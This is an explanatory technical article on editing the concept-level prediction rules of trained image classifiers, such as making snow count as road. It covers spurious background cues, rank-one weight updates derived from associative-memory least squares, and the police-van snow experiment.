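# Rewriting the Concept-Level Prediction Rules of a Trained Image Classifier

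## What is a prediction rule, and what does it mean to rewrite one?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Rewriting a prediction rule is a way to repair a classifier after training by changing a small set of its internal numbers, so that it treats one thing in a picture, such as snow on the ground, as it already treats another, such as road. The technique needs almost no new data. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for classifiers.

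Most classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes such as "collie", "croquet ball" and "ski". Each classifier is a neural network, a stack of layers. A layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and passes the result through a simple function to the next layer. The first layer receives the colours of the pixels. In a convolutional network, long the standard design, a layer applies the same weights at every location of the image, so its output is a grid with a list of numbers at each point. These numbers are the network's features. Features in the early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones often respond to things a person could name, such as fur or a wheel. The last layer turns the features into one score per class, called a logit, and the classifier picks the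 class with the highest score. This report often refers to VGG16 and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks with 16 and 50 layers of weights. A newer design, the vision transformer, cuts the image into patches and combines information across all of them.

Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The network computes its scores for a photograph, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the score of the correct label. This step repeats many millions of times. The procedure doesn't mark which pixels belong to the object. If most photographs of cows also show grass, weights that respond to grass lower the error on "cow", and training strengthens them just as it strengthens the weights that respond to horns.

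A concept here is a feature of an image that people can name, such as snow, road, grass, or a written word. A classifier has a prediction rule when its output depends on a concept, as when it uses a visible road as evidence for "car". The rule is a pattern in the weights, not a line of code, and it can be observed only when changing the concept changes the output.

### Rules that rest on context

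The cow is a real case. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports how a commercial tagging service labelled three photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one cow by the sea, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", and for another, the closest label was "mammal". The paper also measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. A network trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest mislabelled 19% of the animal pictures from those locations and 41% of those from new ones. Cropping every picture to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%, but slightly widened the relative gap between them. Part of the extra error at new locations must therefore come from lighting or the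 camera, rather than from a background object that one could name and edit.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the background more strictly. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Networks trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate when the new background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class. For 87.5% of the objects, they found a background that made a classifier predict the background's class. Classifiers can also predict a class from context alone, when the object is missing. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), for example, photographs of a bird feeder with no bird were still classified as "hummingbird".

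Larger and newer networks still rely on backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, November 2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained jointly on images and text. Removing the natural background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. When objects were pasted onto new backgrounds, every model was less accurate on wholly unrelated backgrounds than on closely related ones, by 9 to 19 points. With the object painted out, six representative models still gave the right label 13.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for a random guess among 1,000 classes. On a minority of backgrounds, more often human environments than nature scenes, accuracy rose as the background became less related to the object. Language models that accept images rely on similar cues, and *SpurLens* (2025), an automatic search for them, lists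 snow as one of the cues for "dog sled".

The usual terms for good and bad rules come from *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021). A core feature is always part of the object, while a spurious feature, or spurious cue, tends to occur with the object but is not part of it. Crowd workers reviewed the five most influential features for each of 232 ImageNet classes and judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious. Most of the strongest rules therefore concern the object itself, but 93 of the 232 classes have at least one that relies on a spurious feature.

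A network can also learn a bad rule when a combination is rare in its training data. Suppose few of the training photographs show a vehicle in snow, and most of those show snowploughs. The network can lower its error by labelling any vehicle in snow "snowplough", but it then mislabels a car on a snowy road. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) says that classifiers are hard to edit because heavily trained models encode rigid behaviours of this kind, shaped by the distribution of their training data.

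### Finding a rule by altering a concept

Ideally, we would test whether a classifier depends on grass by using two photographs that are identical except for the grass. No large collection of such pairs exists, so Santurkar and colleagues make them from existing images.

1. A segmentation model, which is a separate network that assigns each pixel to a named thing, runs over the images and marks where the concept appears.
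2. Style transfer, a technique that repaints a picture with the texture of another while keeping its layout, gives the marked region a new texture. Road becomes snowy, or a wheel becomes wooden. The rest of the image stays as it was.
3. The classifier labels the originals and the altered copies, and the fall in accuracy measures the dependence.

For a concept $c$ and a class $k$, the quantity is

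$$\text{dependence}(c,k) = \text{accuracy on originals} - \text{accuracy on altered copies},$$

with both accuracies taken over images of class $k$ in which the segmentation model found $c$. The procedure needs no new photographs, and it covers any concept that the segmentation model can find.

Tests that alter part of an image show how much the dependence varies. Singla and Feizi used noise instead of a new texture. For the class "drake", noise on any spurious feature lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any core feature lowered it by less than 5%. The dependence also varies between networks. In the pasted pictures of Xiao and colleagues, switching from a matching background to a random one lowered accuracy by 6.0 points for a ResNet-50 and 13.6 points for a MobileNet, a lighter convolutional network, although both had learned from ImageNet. A prediction rule therefore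 belongs to a particular network and class, and the training photographs alone are not enough to determine it.

Style transfer leaves traces, so a classifier might fail because the altered region looks odd rather than because the grass is missing. The drake test partly checks for this. Noise in the core regions caused only a small drop, so odd-looking pixels alone would hardly explain the large drop. Xiao and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing pasted images only with other pasted images, so the damage from cutting and pasting cancels out.

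A second, more serious worry is that style transfer changes texture but leaves shape largely alone. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and found that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, contrary to a widespread belief that texture dominates. If that is right, a large drop after a change of texture is good evidence that the classifier depends on the concept, but a small drop is only weak evidence that it doesn't. For example, a tree with snowy bark still has the outline of a tree, and the classifier may have been using that outline.

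Other researchers remove the concept instead of repainting it, and look at the score instead of the label. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, pair an image $x$ with a copy $x^{\setminus q}$ from which a cue $q$ is gone, and compute

$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q}),$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of the class that the network predicted for the original. A positive value means that the cue supported the prediction, even if the label survives its removal. This catches dependences that accuracy misses, because a cue can add much to a score without deciding the outcome. Wang and Lu keep only pairs in which the effect exceeds a threshold, and discard those with conspicuous editing artefacts. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) does something similar with a generative model that erases the concept from the picture, and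 records the fall in the probability of the class. For someone who plans to edit a classifier, the repainted copy has an advantage over the erased one: it shows the very condition, such as a snowy road, in which the classifier ought to work.

### Three responses to a bad rule

Suppose the test reveals an unwanted rule that makes the classifier label cars on snowy roads as snowploughs. The traditional remedy is to collect photographs of cars in snow, add them to the training set and train again. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) notes that this requires manual work on the data and computation for retraining. Changing the training data can also make a network less accurate on ordinary pictures. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds, so that the background carried no information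 about the label. This network was 17.3 points more accurate on objects with random backgrounds than one trained on ordinary pictures, but it was less accurate on ordinary pictures. The training had removed all use of backgrounds, including helpful uses. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) adds that real images contain several shortcuts at once, and that training against one may strengthen another.

Fine-tuning takes less computation than full retraining because it only trains the finished network a little further on a few labelled examples. It adjusts either a single layer (local fine-tuning) or that layer and all later ones (global fine-tuning). A handful of images can be enough to change the network's labels for those images, but with so few examples the network can also overfit to their incidental details. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) warn of this problem in *Learning Where to Edit Vision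 Transformers* when all the weights of a large model adapt to one sample.

Both remedies specify the desired change indirectly, a weakness that more data or care only partly removes. The engineer wants the network to treat snow on the ground as it treats road, but the training algorithm receives only pictures labelled "car". Many changes to the weights would fit those labels. The network could learn to ignore the ground, which is fairly harmless, but it could also learn to treat snow as evidence for "car", or memorise the particular cars. If the engineer adds snowy cars without snowy trucks and bicycles, the new pictures are decent evidence that snow indicates "car".

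To edit the rule directly, an engineer specifies a concept instead of a label. The engineer takes a photograph of a car on a road and makes a copy with snow in place of the road. This pair is called an exemplar, and the class it comes from is the target class. Without using the label "car", the engineer then makes a small change to one layer's weights so that the layer produces the same features for the snow in the copy as it did for the road in the original. The later layers are unchanged, and because the features they now receive for snow resemble those for road, they should treat snow as they treated road.

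This direct approach requires someone to diagnose the error first. Yang, Huang and colleagues object that the user of the 2021 method must know the new concept, where it lies in the image and which familiar concept should replace it, when in practice users often know only that the label was wrong. The alteration test provides some of that knowledge, but only for concepts that the segmentation model can find and that the user thought to try.

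### What an edit has to achieve

Researchers who edit models, at first mostly language models, judge an edit by three criteria. These are stated formally in the 2024 work on vision transformers. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output of the classifier with weights $\theta$ on image $x$, and let $\theta^{(e)}$ be the weights after the edit.

- Reliability: for the example used in the edit, with correct label $y$, the edited model gives $f(x;\theta^{(e)}) = y$.
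- Generalisation: for neighbouring images that played no part in the edit, the edited model also gives the correct label.
- Locality: for all other images, $f(x';\theta^{(e)}) = f(x';\theta)$. The output stays as it was.

Meeting only one or two of these conditions is easy but not useful. For example, a network that answers "car" to everything meets the first, and a lookup table that intercepts one photograph and leaves the rest to the original network meets the first and third. Meeting all three is hard because a change strong enough to reach unseen images of snow is likely to affect some images without snow as well. Any unintended change in behaviour is a side effect. Locality preserves the original network's mistakes as well as its correct predictions, because the condition compares the edited network with the original, not with the correct labels.

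How far an edit should generalize depends on which images count as neighbours of the one used to make it. The vision-transformer paper defines neighbours as images that are similar in meaning, such as members of the same category or subpopulation. Rewriting a rule at the level of concepts requires a broader definition, in which the neighbours are all images that contain the concept, whatever their class. An edit made from one image of a car in snow should then also help with buses and bicycles in snow, even though no images of either were used to make it. If it helps only with cars, it has corrected predictions for one class and left the model's treatment of snow mostly unchanged.

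### When the request itself is wrong

An edit that makes snow count as road applies wherever the network detects snow, so it can do harm in images where snow was useful evidence. Skis, for example, are thin and often occupy few pixels, and a white slope around them is a strong hint that the label is "ski". After the edit, the later layers process the slope as road and the hint is lost, so the classifier gets worse at recognising skis even if the edit worked exactly as intended. Santurkar and colleagues recognise this limit and exclude from their tests any concept-class pair in which the concept is essential to the label.

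Under Singla and Feizi's definition, snow is not essential to the class "ski", because it is not part of a ski. In practice, though, it is close to essential for trained networks. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi identify 15 classes, including "ski", for which the five most influential features were all spurious. The objects in these classes tend to be small and off-centre. When the researchers blanked them out, a vision transformer still gave the images their original label more than half the time. An edit that breaks such a network's reliance on snow loses correct answers, so the person who runs the classifier would first need to give it another way to find skis. This is true even if one argues that the network never recognised skis and that the edit only reveals this.

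Reliance on context is not always a fault. Xiao and colleagues found that about 35% of the images in their test set needed the background for a correct label. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) shows a dog that is nearly impossible to identify without its owners in the picture, and a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow suggests a snow leopard. Snow is misleading for the cheetah, helpful for the skis and irrelevant to the car. Treating snow as road works for the car and might help with the cheetah, but it is wrong for the skis, so the engineer has to check the classes in which snow occurs before deciding whether to rewrite the rule.

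## How does changing one layer make a network treat snow as road?

The edit must change one layer's weights so that the layer turns snow features into road features. Many changes would do this, but most would also alter how the layer processes grass, sky and car doors. Choosing a good one requires a description of what the layer already does with its inputs and a measure of how much a change disturbs that behavior. Both come from work in the early 1970s that treated a matrix of connections as a memory.

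### A layer as a memory

A list of features enters the layer at each location of the image. This list is the key, $k$. Ignoring for now the simple function at its end, the layer multiplies the key by its matrix of weights, $W$, and the result is the value, $v$:

$$v = Wk$$

At a location that shows snow, the key is a list of numbers typical of snow, and the value is the layer's output for that key. The layer works like a lookup table, but all its key-value pairs share the same weights, so changing one pair can alter the others.

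Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, showed how to fill such a table from scratch. To store a pair, he added to the matrix the product $vk^\top$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $v_i k_j$. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, reached the same rule from a model of nerve cells in which the connection between two cells changes in proportion to the product of their activities. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), a review of such memories, gives an example with the key $(0,1,0)$ and an empty matrix of two rows and three columns. Adding the product puts $v$ in the middle column and leaves the rest at zero. Multiplying the matrix by the same key then returns the middle column, which is $v$.

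With many pairs in the matrix, $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$, and recall with the key $k_j$ gives

$$Wk_j = v_j\,(k_j^\top k_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i\,(k_i^\top k_j).$$

If the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the sum on the right is zero and recall is exact. Otherwise, each of the other values is added to the result in proportion to the inner product of its key with $k_j$. Kohonen called this crosstalk. It makes recall inexact, but it also lets a key that only resembles a stored one retrieve most of the stored value. In a simulation, Kohonen stored two patterns of 140 elements each and recovered most of each from an incomplete copy. The same effect lets an edit made for the snow in one photograph also affect the snow in another.

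A matrix with $n$ columns has room for only $n$ keys at right angles, far fewer than a trained layer meets. Kohonen (1973), in a paper with Matti Ruohonen, got around part of this by choosing the matrix differently. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and the values as the columns of $V$. Then pick the $W$ with the smallest total squared error, $\|V - WK\|^2$. This $W$ satisfies what statisticians call the normal equation:

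$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

Recall is now exact whenever no key is a weighted sum of the others, whatever the angles between them. If there are too many keys to meet this condition, recall is approximate, but no other matrix has a smaller total error.

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed treating a trained layer as a memory of key-value pairs, although training sets its weights for a different purpose. They worked on image generators, which turn random numbers into pictures of things such as churches or horses. They observed that a given key in these networks tends to match similar places in many images. If so, changing the value that goes with one key changes a whole concept. They pasted a hat onto one horse, selected four other horse heads, and changed one layer. The generator then drew hats on horses in various poses and settings, although its training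 photographs contained no horses with hats. In a blog post on the work, Bau (2020) compared his earlier method to editing the fields of a single database record, and the new one to editing the logic of the program.

Convolutional layers need rearranging to fit the formula $v = Wk$, but their computation stays the same. Bau and colleagues give the sizes for a layer that takes in 512 features per location and produces 256, using a three-by-three window. The key has 512 numbers. Because of the window, it contributes to nine output locations, so its value is a patch of $9 \times 256 = 2{,}304$ numbers, and $W$ is a matrix with 2,304 rows and 512 columns.

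### Storing one new pair

Let $k_*$ be the key for snow and $v_*$ the value that the layer currently produces for road. The current weights, $W_0$, turn the snow key into $W_0k_*$. Adding $v_*k_*^\top$ to the matrix would add the road value to the old snow value instead of replacing it. The delta rule, an older correction, avoids this by storing only the difference, $v_* - W_0k_*$. The snow key then produces the road value, but the rule doesn't specify how the layer should treat other keys.

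Bau and colleagues settle it by requiring the least total disturbance. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer meets in ordinary images, and let $V = W_0K$ be its present outputs for them. The new weights $W_1$ should solve

$$\min_W \|V - WK\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Wk_* = v_*.$$

The solution depends on the ordinary keys only through one matrix, the key statistics:

$$C = KK^\top = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top$$

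Each diagonal entry of $C$ is the sum of one feature's squared strengths over all the keys. Each off-diagonal entry measures how much two features occur together.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), a paper on language models, gives the full derivation in its appendix. The derivation is the textbook treatment of least squares with an equality constraint.

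1. The old weights satisfy the normal equation, $W_0C = VK^\top$.
2. To include the constraint, introduce a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each row of $W$, and look for a stationary point of $\tfrac{1}{2}\|WK - V\|^2 - \Lambda^\top(Wk_* - v_*)$.
3. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives $W_1C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$.
4. Subtracting the equation in step 1 leaves $(W_1 - W_0)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Since $C$ is symmetric, multiplying by its inverse gives

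$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top.$$

5. Putting this into the constraint $W_1k_* = v_*$ yields the multipliers:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The change to the weights is one column vector times one row vector, which gives a rank-one matrix, so Yang and colleagues call the method rank-one editing. Step 4 works only if $C$ has an inverse, so the sampled keys must span the feature space.

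*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the same least-squares algebra to change thousands of facts in a language model at once, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to a newer type of language model. These derivations often assume that training left the weights at the least-squares optimum for the pairs the layer had learned. The result doesn't depend on this assumption, which is a strong one for a layer trained for some other goal. Here $V$ stands for the layer's present outputs, so $W_0$ fits them perfectly by definition and step 1 holds for any network.

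In the formula, the row vector $C^{-1}k_*$ depends only on the key statistics and the snow key, so the weights move along the same input direction whether snow should become road, grass or bare concrete. The target value $v_*$ affects only $\Lambda$, which sets how far each row of the matrix moves along that direction. In the layer described above, this leaves 2,304 numbers to choose, out of 1,179,648 weights. One exemplar is enough to determine $\Lambda$, whereas a handful of images could not determine all the weights. The key statistics depend on the network and not on the edit, so an engineer can compute them once and reuse them.

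### How much of the edit other keys receive

The same formula gives the side effects of the edit inside the layer. For any key $k$, the output changes by

$$(W_1 - W_0)k = (v_* - W_0k_*)\cdot\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The vector in brackets is the difference between the road value and the old snow value. The edit moves every key's output along this vector, and the fraction on the right, the overlap factor, sets how far. The factor is 1 for the snow key and 0 for any key that the edit leaves alone. When it is negative, the output moves away from road and further towards snow. Because the layer is linear, a key twice as strong as the snow key has an overlap factor of 2.

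Without $C^{-1}$, the fraction would be an ordinary inner product divided by the squared length of the snow key, much like Kohonen's crosstalk. Including $C^{-1}$ is equivalent to rescaling all keys by $C^{-1/2}$, which Bau and colleagues call whitening, and then taking the ordinary inner product. The rescaling shrinks directions that many keys share and stretches those that few keys use. This makes a large difference in image networks because most layers end in ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The keys entering the next layer therefore contain no negative numbers, so the inner product of any two is never negative and is usually positive. Without the correction, nearly every location of every image would receive some share of the snow edit.

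Adding up the squared changes over all the stored keys gives a compact expression for the total disturbance:

$$\frac{\|v_* - W_0k_*\|^2}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The denominator is large when $k_*$ points in a direction that is rare among ordinary keys. This measure is therefore smaller for rewriting a concept that was rare in the images used to compute $C$ than for rewriting one that appears everywhere, such as sky.

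A layer with two features is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that $W_0$ is the identity matrix, so that each value equals its key, and that the layer has three stored keys: snow $(1,0)$, road $(0,1)$ and a third one, $(1,1)$, in which both features are active. Snow should now produce what road produces, so $v_* = (0,1)$. Summing the products of the keys with their transposes gives

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix}2/3\\-1/3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_*^\top C^{-1}k_* = \frac{2}{3}.$$

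The difference $v_* - W_0k_*$ is $(-1,1)$. Dividing it by $2/3$ gives $\Lambda = (-3/2,\ 3/2)$, and the edited matrix is

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-3/2\\3/2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2/3&-1/3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1/2\\1&1/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The simpler edit moves the weights along $k_*$ itself. Gradient descent on this pair alone would move a linear layer in the same direction, because the gradient is the error times $k_*^\top$.

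| Key | Output before | Output after, along $C^{-1}k_*$ | Overlap factor | Output after, along $k_*$ | Overlap factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Road (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | −1/2 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Third (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1/2, 3/2) | 1/2 | (0, 2) | 1 |
| Total squared change | | 3 | | 4 | |

Both edits give snow the value $(0,1)$, which accounts for 2 units of the total in each case. The unwanted change is therefore 1 unit with $C^{-1}$ and 2 units without it. The least-squares edit has the lower total, but it splits the unwanted change between road and the third key, while the simpler edit puts it all on the third key. After the least-squares edit, snow produces the old road value and road produces something else, so the layer still doesn't treat them alike. The criterion minimises the sum over all keys and doesn't protect the concept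 that the engineer wants to copy.

Frequent keys get more protection. If the stored keys include 100 copies of road instead of one, the overlap factor of road shrinks from −1/2 to −1/101, and that of the third key grows to 100/101. The images used to compute $C$ therefore determine which behaviour the edit best preserves. Real layers have hundreds of features instead of two, which makes it much easier to find a direction that overlaps with snow and little else. But they also have so many keys that some will still overlap with that direction.

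Some editing methods don't use $C$. *SALVE* (2025) uses a rank-one change along the key itself as a baseline for removing a class from ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. The key is the list of features that enters the last layer for a typical image of the class. The target value is the original list of logits, with the logit of the unwanted class set to a large negative number such as −10. Only one logit differs, so only one row of the matrix changes. No feature is negative, so the edit lowers that class's score for almost every image. This is harmless or even useful when the goal is to suppress the class everywhere, but it would be a fault in an edit meant to affect snow and leave other surfaces alone.

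Some evidence from a language model suggests that the correction is worth including. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares the rank-one update with a method that writes a new association into a single spare unit of the network. Bringing the new answer into the model's top ten raised the loss on other text by 0.0681 nats with the rank-one update and by 0.0016 nats with the spare unit. Despite that fortyfold difference, the paper singles out the term with $C$ as the part of the rank-one method worth keeping.

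### When the layer is not linear

The formula for $\Lambda$ is exact for a linear layer, but the layers of image networks are only partly linear. They multiply by $W$, then add biases, normalise and apply ReLU. Because the window is three-by-three, the output at one location is also a sum of contributions from nine neighbouring keys, so no single key determines it.

Bau and colleagues keep the direction from the linear case, $d = C^{-1}k_*$, and find $\Lambda$ by numerical search. With $f(k;W)$ as the output of the whole layer, including the non-linear steps, they solve

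$$\Lambda = \arg\min_{\Lambda}\ \|v_* - f(k_*;\ W_0 + \Lambda d^\top)\|.$$

The justification for extending the method to non-linear layers is that the derivation fixes only the input side of the weight matrix, while the non-linear steps act on its output side. This makes the extension plausible but doesn't prove it. The least-disturbance property held for the linear layer, but ReLU can hide some changes and let others through. The overlap factor still describes how the products $Wk$ shift relative to one another, but only before the later steps of the layer transform them.

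In practice they mostly used a variant called projected gradient descent. It adjusts all the layer's weights freely, and every ten steps it discards any part of the accumulated change outside the allowed direction. They compared this with less constrained alternatives by editing a generator of church pictures to replace domes with spires or trees. A separate network counted how many dome pixels had changed to the requested kind. They measured unwanted change in the rest of the picture with a perceptual distance, which is 0 for identical images.

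| Method | Domes to spires: pixels changed | Change elsewhere | Domes to trees: pixels changed | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| Direct search for $\Lambda$ | 80.0% | 0.10 | 59.4% | 0.13 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |

Restricting the edit to a direction reduces unwanted change by a factor of ten or more, but its effect on the requested change is less clear. In a third test, which made a face generator produce more smiles, the restricted edit raised the share of smiling faces from 78.4% to 84.4%, while editing one layer without the restriction raised it to 90.9%. Bau and colleagues also allowed the spire edit ten directions, despite the name "rank-one". The tree edit had only one, and it changed fewer than half of the dome pixels.

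One experiment by Bau and colleagues comes close to editing a prediction rule in a classifier. A model that generates kitchen pictures had learned that bright windows go with reflections on tables. Using 15 pairs of scenes, with and without windows, they built an edit that swapped bright and dim reflections. After a rank-one change to a single layer, adding a window to a kitchen made the reflections weaker. The edit had reversed a dependence between two distant parts of the image without removing the windows.

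### Building the snow edit for a classifier

A person editing an image generator can paste a hat into a picture and look at the result. A classifier doesn't turn its inner features back into a picture, so the target value has to come from somewhere else. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* takes it from the original photograph in the exemplar. The published code for the classifier edit builds in part on Bau and colleagues' code.

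1. Pass the altered image, with the snow, through all the layers before the one to edit. The features that arrive there are the keys.
2. Pass the original image, with the road, through the same layers and through the layer to edit, with its old weights. The features that come out are the values.
3. Use a mask to select the locations where the two images differ, and pair each key with the value at the same location.
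4. Compute $C$ from a large set of ordinary images, and from it the direction of the edit.
5. Adjust $\Lambda$ until the layer's output for the altered image is as close as possible to the values.

For the altered image $x'$, the original $x$ and a set $M$ of selected locations, the last step amounts to

$$\min_{\Lambda}\ \sum_{p \in M}\left\|f_p(x;\,W_0) - f_p(x';\,W_0 + \Lambda d^\top)\right\|^2,$$

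where $f_p$ is the layer's output at location $p$. The two images have to match location by location, which is why the procedure repaints the road in one photograph. With two separate photographs, one of a car in snow and one of a car on a road, the snow in one might line up with a wheel or the sky in the other, and the layer would learn a meaningless replacement.

The mask focuses the edit on the ground, but it doesn't separate the ground cleanly from the rest of the picture. Late in the network, the features at each location draw on a large part of the picture, so those at the car's door may carry some trace of the snow below it. Santurkar and colleagues used no mask in their snow edit, so the sum runs over the whole grid. Where snow has changed little, the two outputs nearly agree from the start, and these locations mostly limit how much the edit changes the layer's behavior. How much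 a mask helps has to be tested by experiment.

Even one exemplar supplies many keys, one for each patch of snow, and they differ with light, shadow and whatever stands nearby. A rank-one edit has room for a single direction, so the method has to condense them. Santurkar and colleagues replace $k_*$ in the formula with the top eigenvector of the keys, which is the direction along which the keys have the largest total squared length. The direction of the edit is then

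$$d = C^{-1}u, \qquad \text{where } u \text{ is the top eigenvector of } \sum_{p \in M} k_p k_p^\top.$$

Bau and colleagues do something similar for generators, but they whiten the keys before finding the eigenvector, so that features common to all images influence the choice less. They can also keep several eigenvectors when one isn't enough, as in a rank-three edit that removed glasses from faces. For a single key, both methods reduce to $C^{-1}k_*$. With many keys, no $\Lambda$ can in general satisfy every pair, so the derivation's exact constraint becomes a best fit.

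The method works the same way with several exemplars as with one. It pools the pairs from all of them and looks for one direction and one $\Lambda$ that fit the whole collection, so three photographs of cars on snowy roads produce a single edit rather than three successive ones. A good set of exemplars varies everything except the concept. If the cars differ in colour, position and model but the snow stays, the direction that the keys share is more likely to represent snow. If the photographs are near-identical shots of the same red car, that direction could instead represent snow beside red paint.

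The procedure never uses the label "car". The search minimises the distance between features at the output of the edited layer, well before the network computes class scores. If the features matched perfectly at every location, the later layers would receive the same input for both images, and the classifier would give the snowy picture exactly the same scores as the original. Any mistake the classifier makes on the original, dry-road image therefore carries over to the snowy one. The engineer needs no labelled data, though, and the original can show any object, including one outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

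The edit uses the road's features as its target, so snow contributes to each class whatever road contributed to it. An edit made from images of cars should therefore help with buses too. If the error were based on the label instead, the edit could turn snow into evidence for cars, as fine-tuning can.

Residual networks such as ResNet-50 need an extra rule. Their layers come in blocks, and a skip connection carries a copy of each block's input around the block and adds it to the output:

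$$\text{output} = F(x) + x$$

Here $x$ is the block's input, and $F$ is what the layers inside it compute. An edit changes $F$, but the copy of $x$ still carries the old snow features into the sum. Santurkar and colleagues edit only the last layer of a block. A change there goes straight into the sum, where it can offset at least part of what the copy carries. If the edit were earlier in the block, the remaining layers would transform the change first, making it harder to control what reaches the sum. VGG16 has no skip connections, so this rule doesn't apply to it. Finding the best of the permitted layers requires testing.

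For the snow edit, Santurkar and colleagues changed layer 12 using 20,000 steps of Adam, a standard form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number it adjusts. The base step size was 0.0001, and an edit took a little more than a minute. Bau and colleagues used about 2,000 much larger steps to edit their generators, which took about eight seconds per edit on a single graphics processor. Neither time includes finding the faulty rule and preparing the exemplar, which a person has to do and which probably takes longer than the edit.

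Santurkar and colleagues computed $C$ from the keys of test images. The calculation uses no labels, and $C$ contains only sums over a very large number of locations, so it can't store individual pictures. But the edit then protects the directions that matter in the same images used to check for side effects. An engineer who wants an independent measure of the damage can compute $C$ from training images and keep the test set for the check.

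## How far does the new rule reach beyond the example it was made from?

The snow edit never uses the label of the photograph it starts from, so an edit made with a picture of one kind of vehicle should help with every other kind. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* tests this on a small set of real photographs and on a large set of artificially altered ones.

### One police van in artificial snow

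Santurkar and colleagues took an ImageNet photograph of a police van, marked the road by hand and covered it with a snow texture from Flickr. They used this single example to edit a VGG16 classifier trained on ImageNet. To test the result, they collected Flickr photographs of seven other classes in heavy snow: racing car, army tank, fire truck, car wheel, traffic light, school bus and scooter. Each class had about 20 photographs except traffic light, which had nine, so the whole test used roughly 130 images.

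The edited network was more accurate on these photographs across several classes. Before the edit, for example, it had labelled a racing car "amphibian" (an amphibious vehicle), a scooter "snowmobile", and both a car wheel and a traffic light "snowplough". Afterwards it labelled all four correctly. The paper charts each class's accuracy as an unnumbered bar, so it gives no exact error rates.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same network on the same image of a snowy police van with its correct label. Neither local nor global fine-tuning improved accuracy on the snowy photographs.

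The exemplar came from none of the seven test classes, and two of them, car wheel and traffic light, are not vehicles. Learning more about police vans would not easily explain gains on these classes. The racing car result also fits the intended mechanism. Restyling the road in ordinary ImageNet pictures made the network worse at recognising racing cars, so it uses road as evidence for that class. Snow hides this evidence, and the edit should restore it.

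A weaker effect could produce the same corrections, though. The edit might only stop snow from counting as evidence for "snowplough", without making it count as road. Either change would turn "snowplough" back into "school bus", so accuracy can't show which one happened. One would have to check whether snow under a bus now adds as much to the score for "school bus" as dry road does.

The classes are also small. One photograph accounts for 5 percentage points in a class of 20 and 11 points in the class of nine. Testing the same photographs before and after the edit helps. If an edit has no real effect and is as likely to spoil a label as to correct it, five changed labels will all be corrections only once in 32 tries. But two changed labels will both be corrections once in four tries, which would look like a gain of ten points in a class of 20. The test is therefore decent evidence for an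 overall improvement but poor evidence about any single class. It also covers only one edit from one exemplar, and testing more classes can't show how much the result depends on that particular police van.

In one respect this test is stricter than the larger one. The researchers took the edit's settings, such as the layer and the step size, from their work on the altered images rather than tuning them on the snowy photographs.

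### A benchmark of altered images

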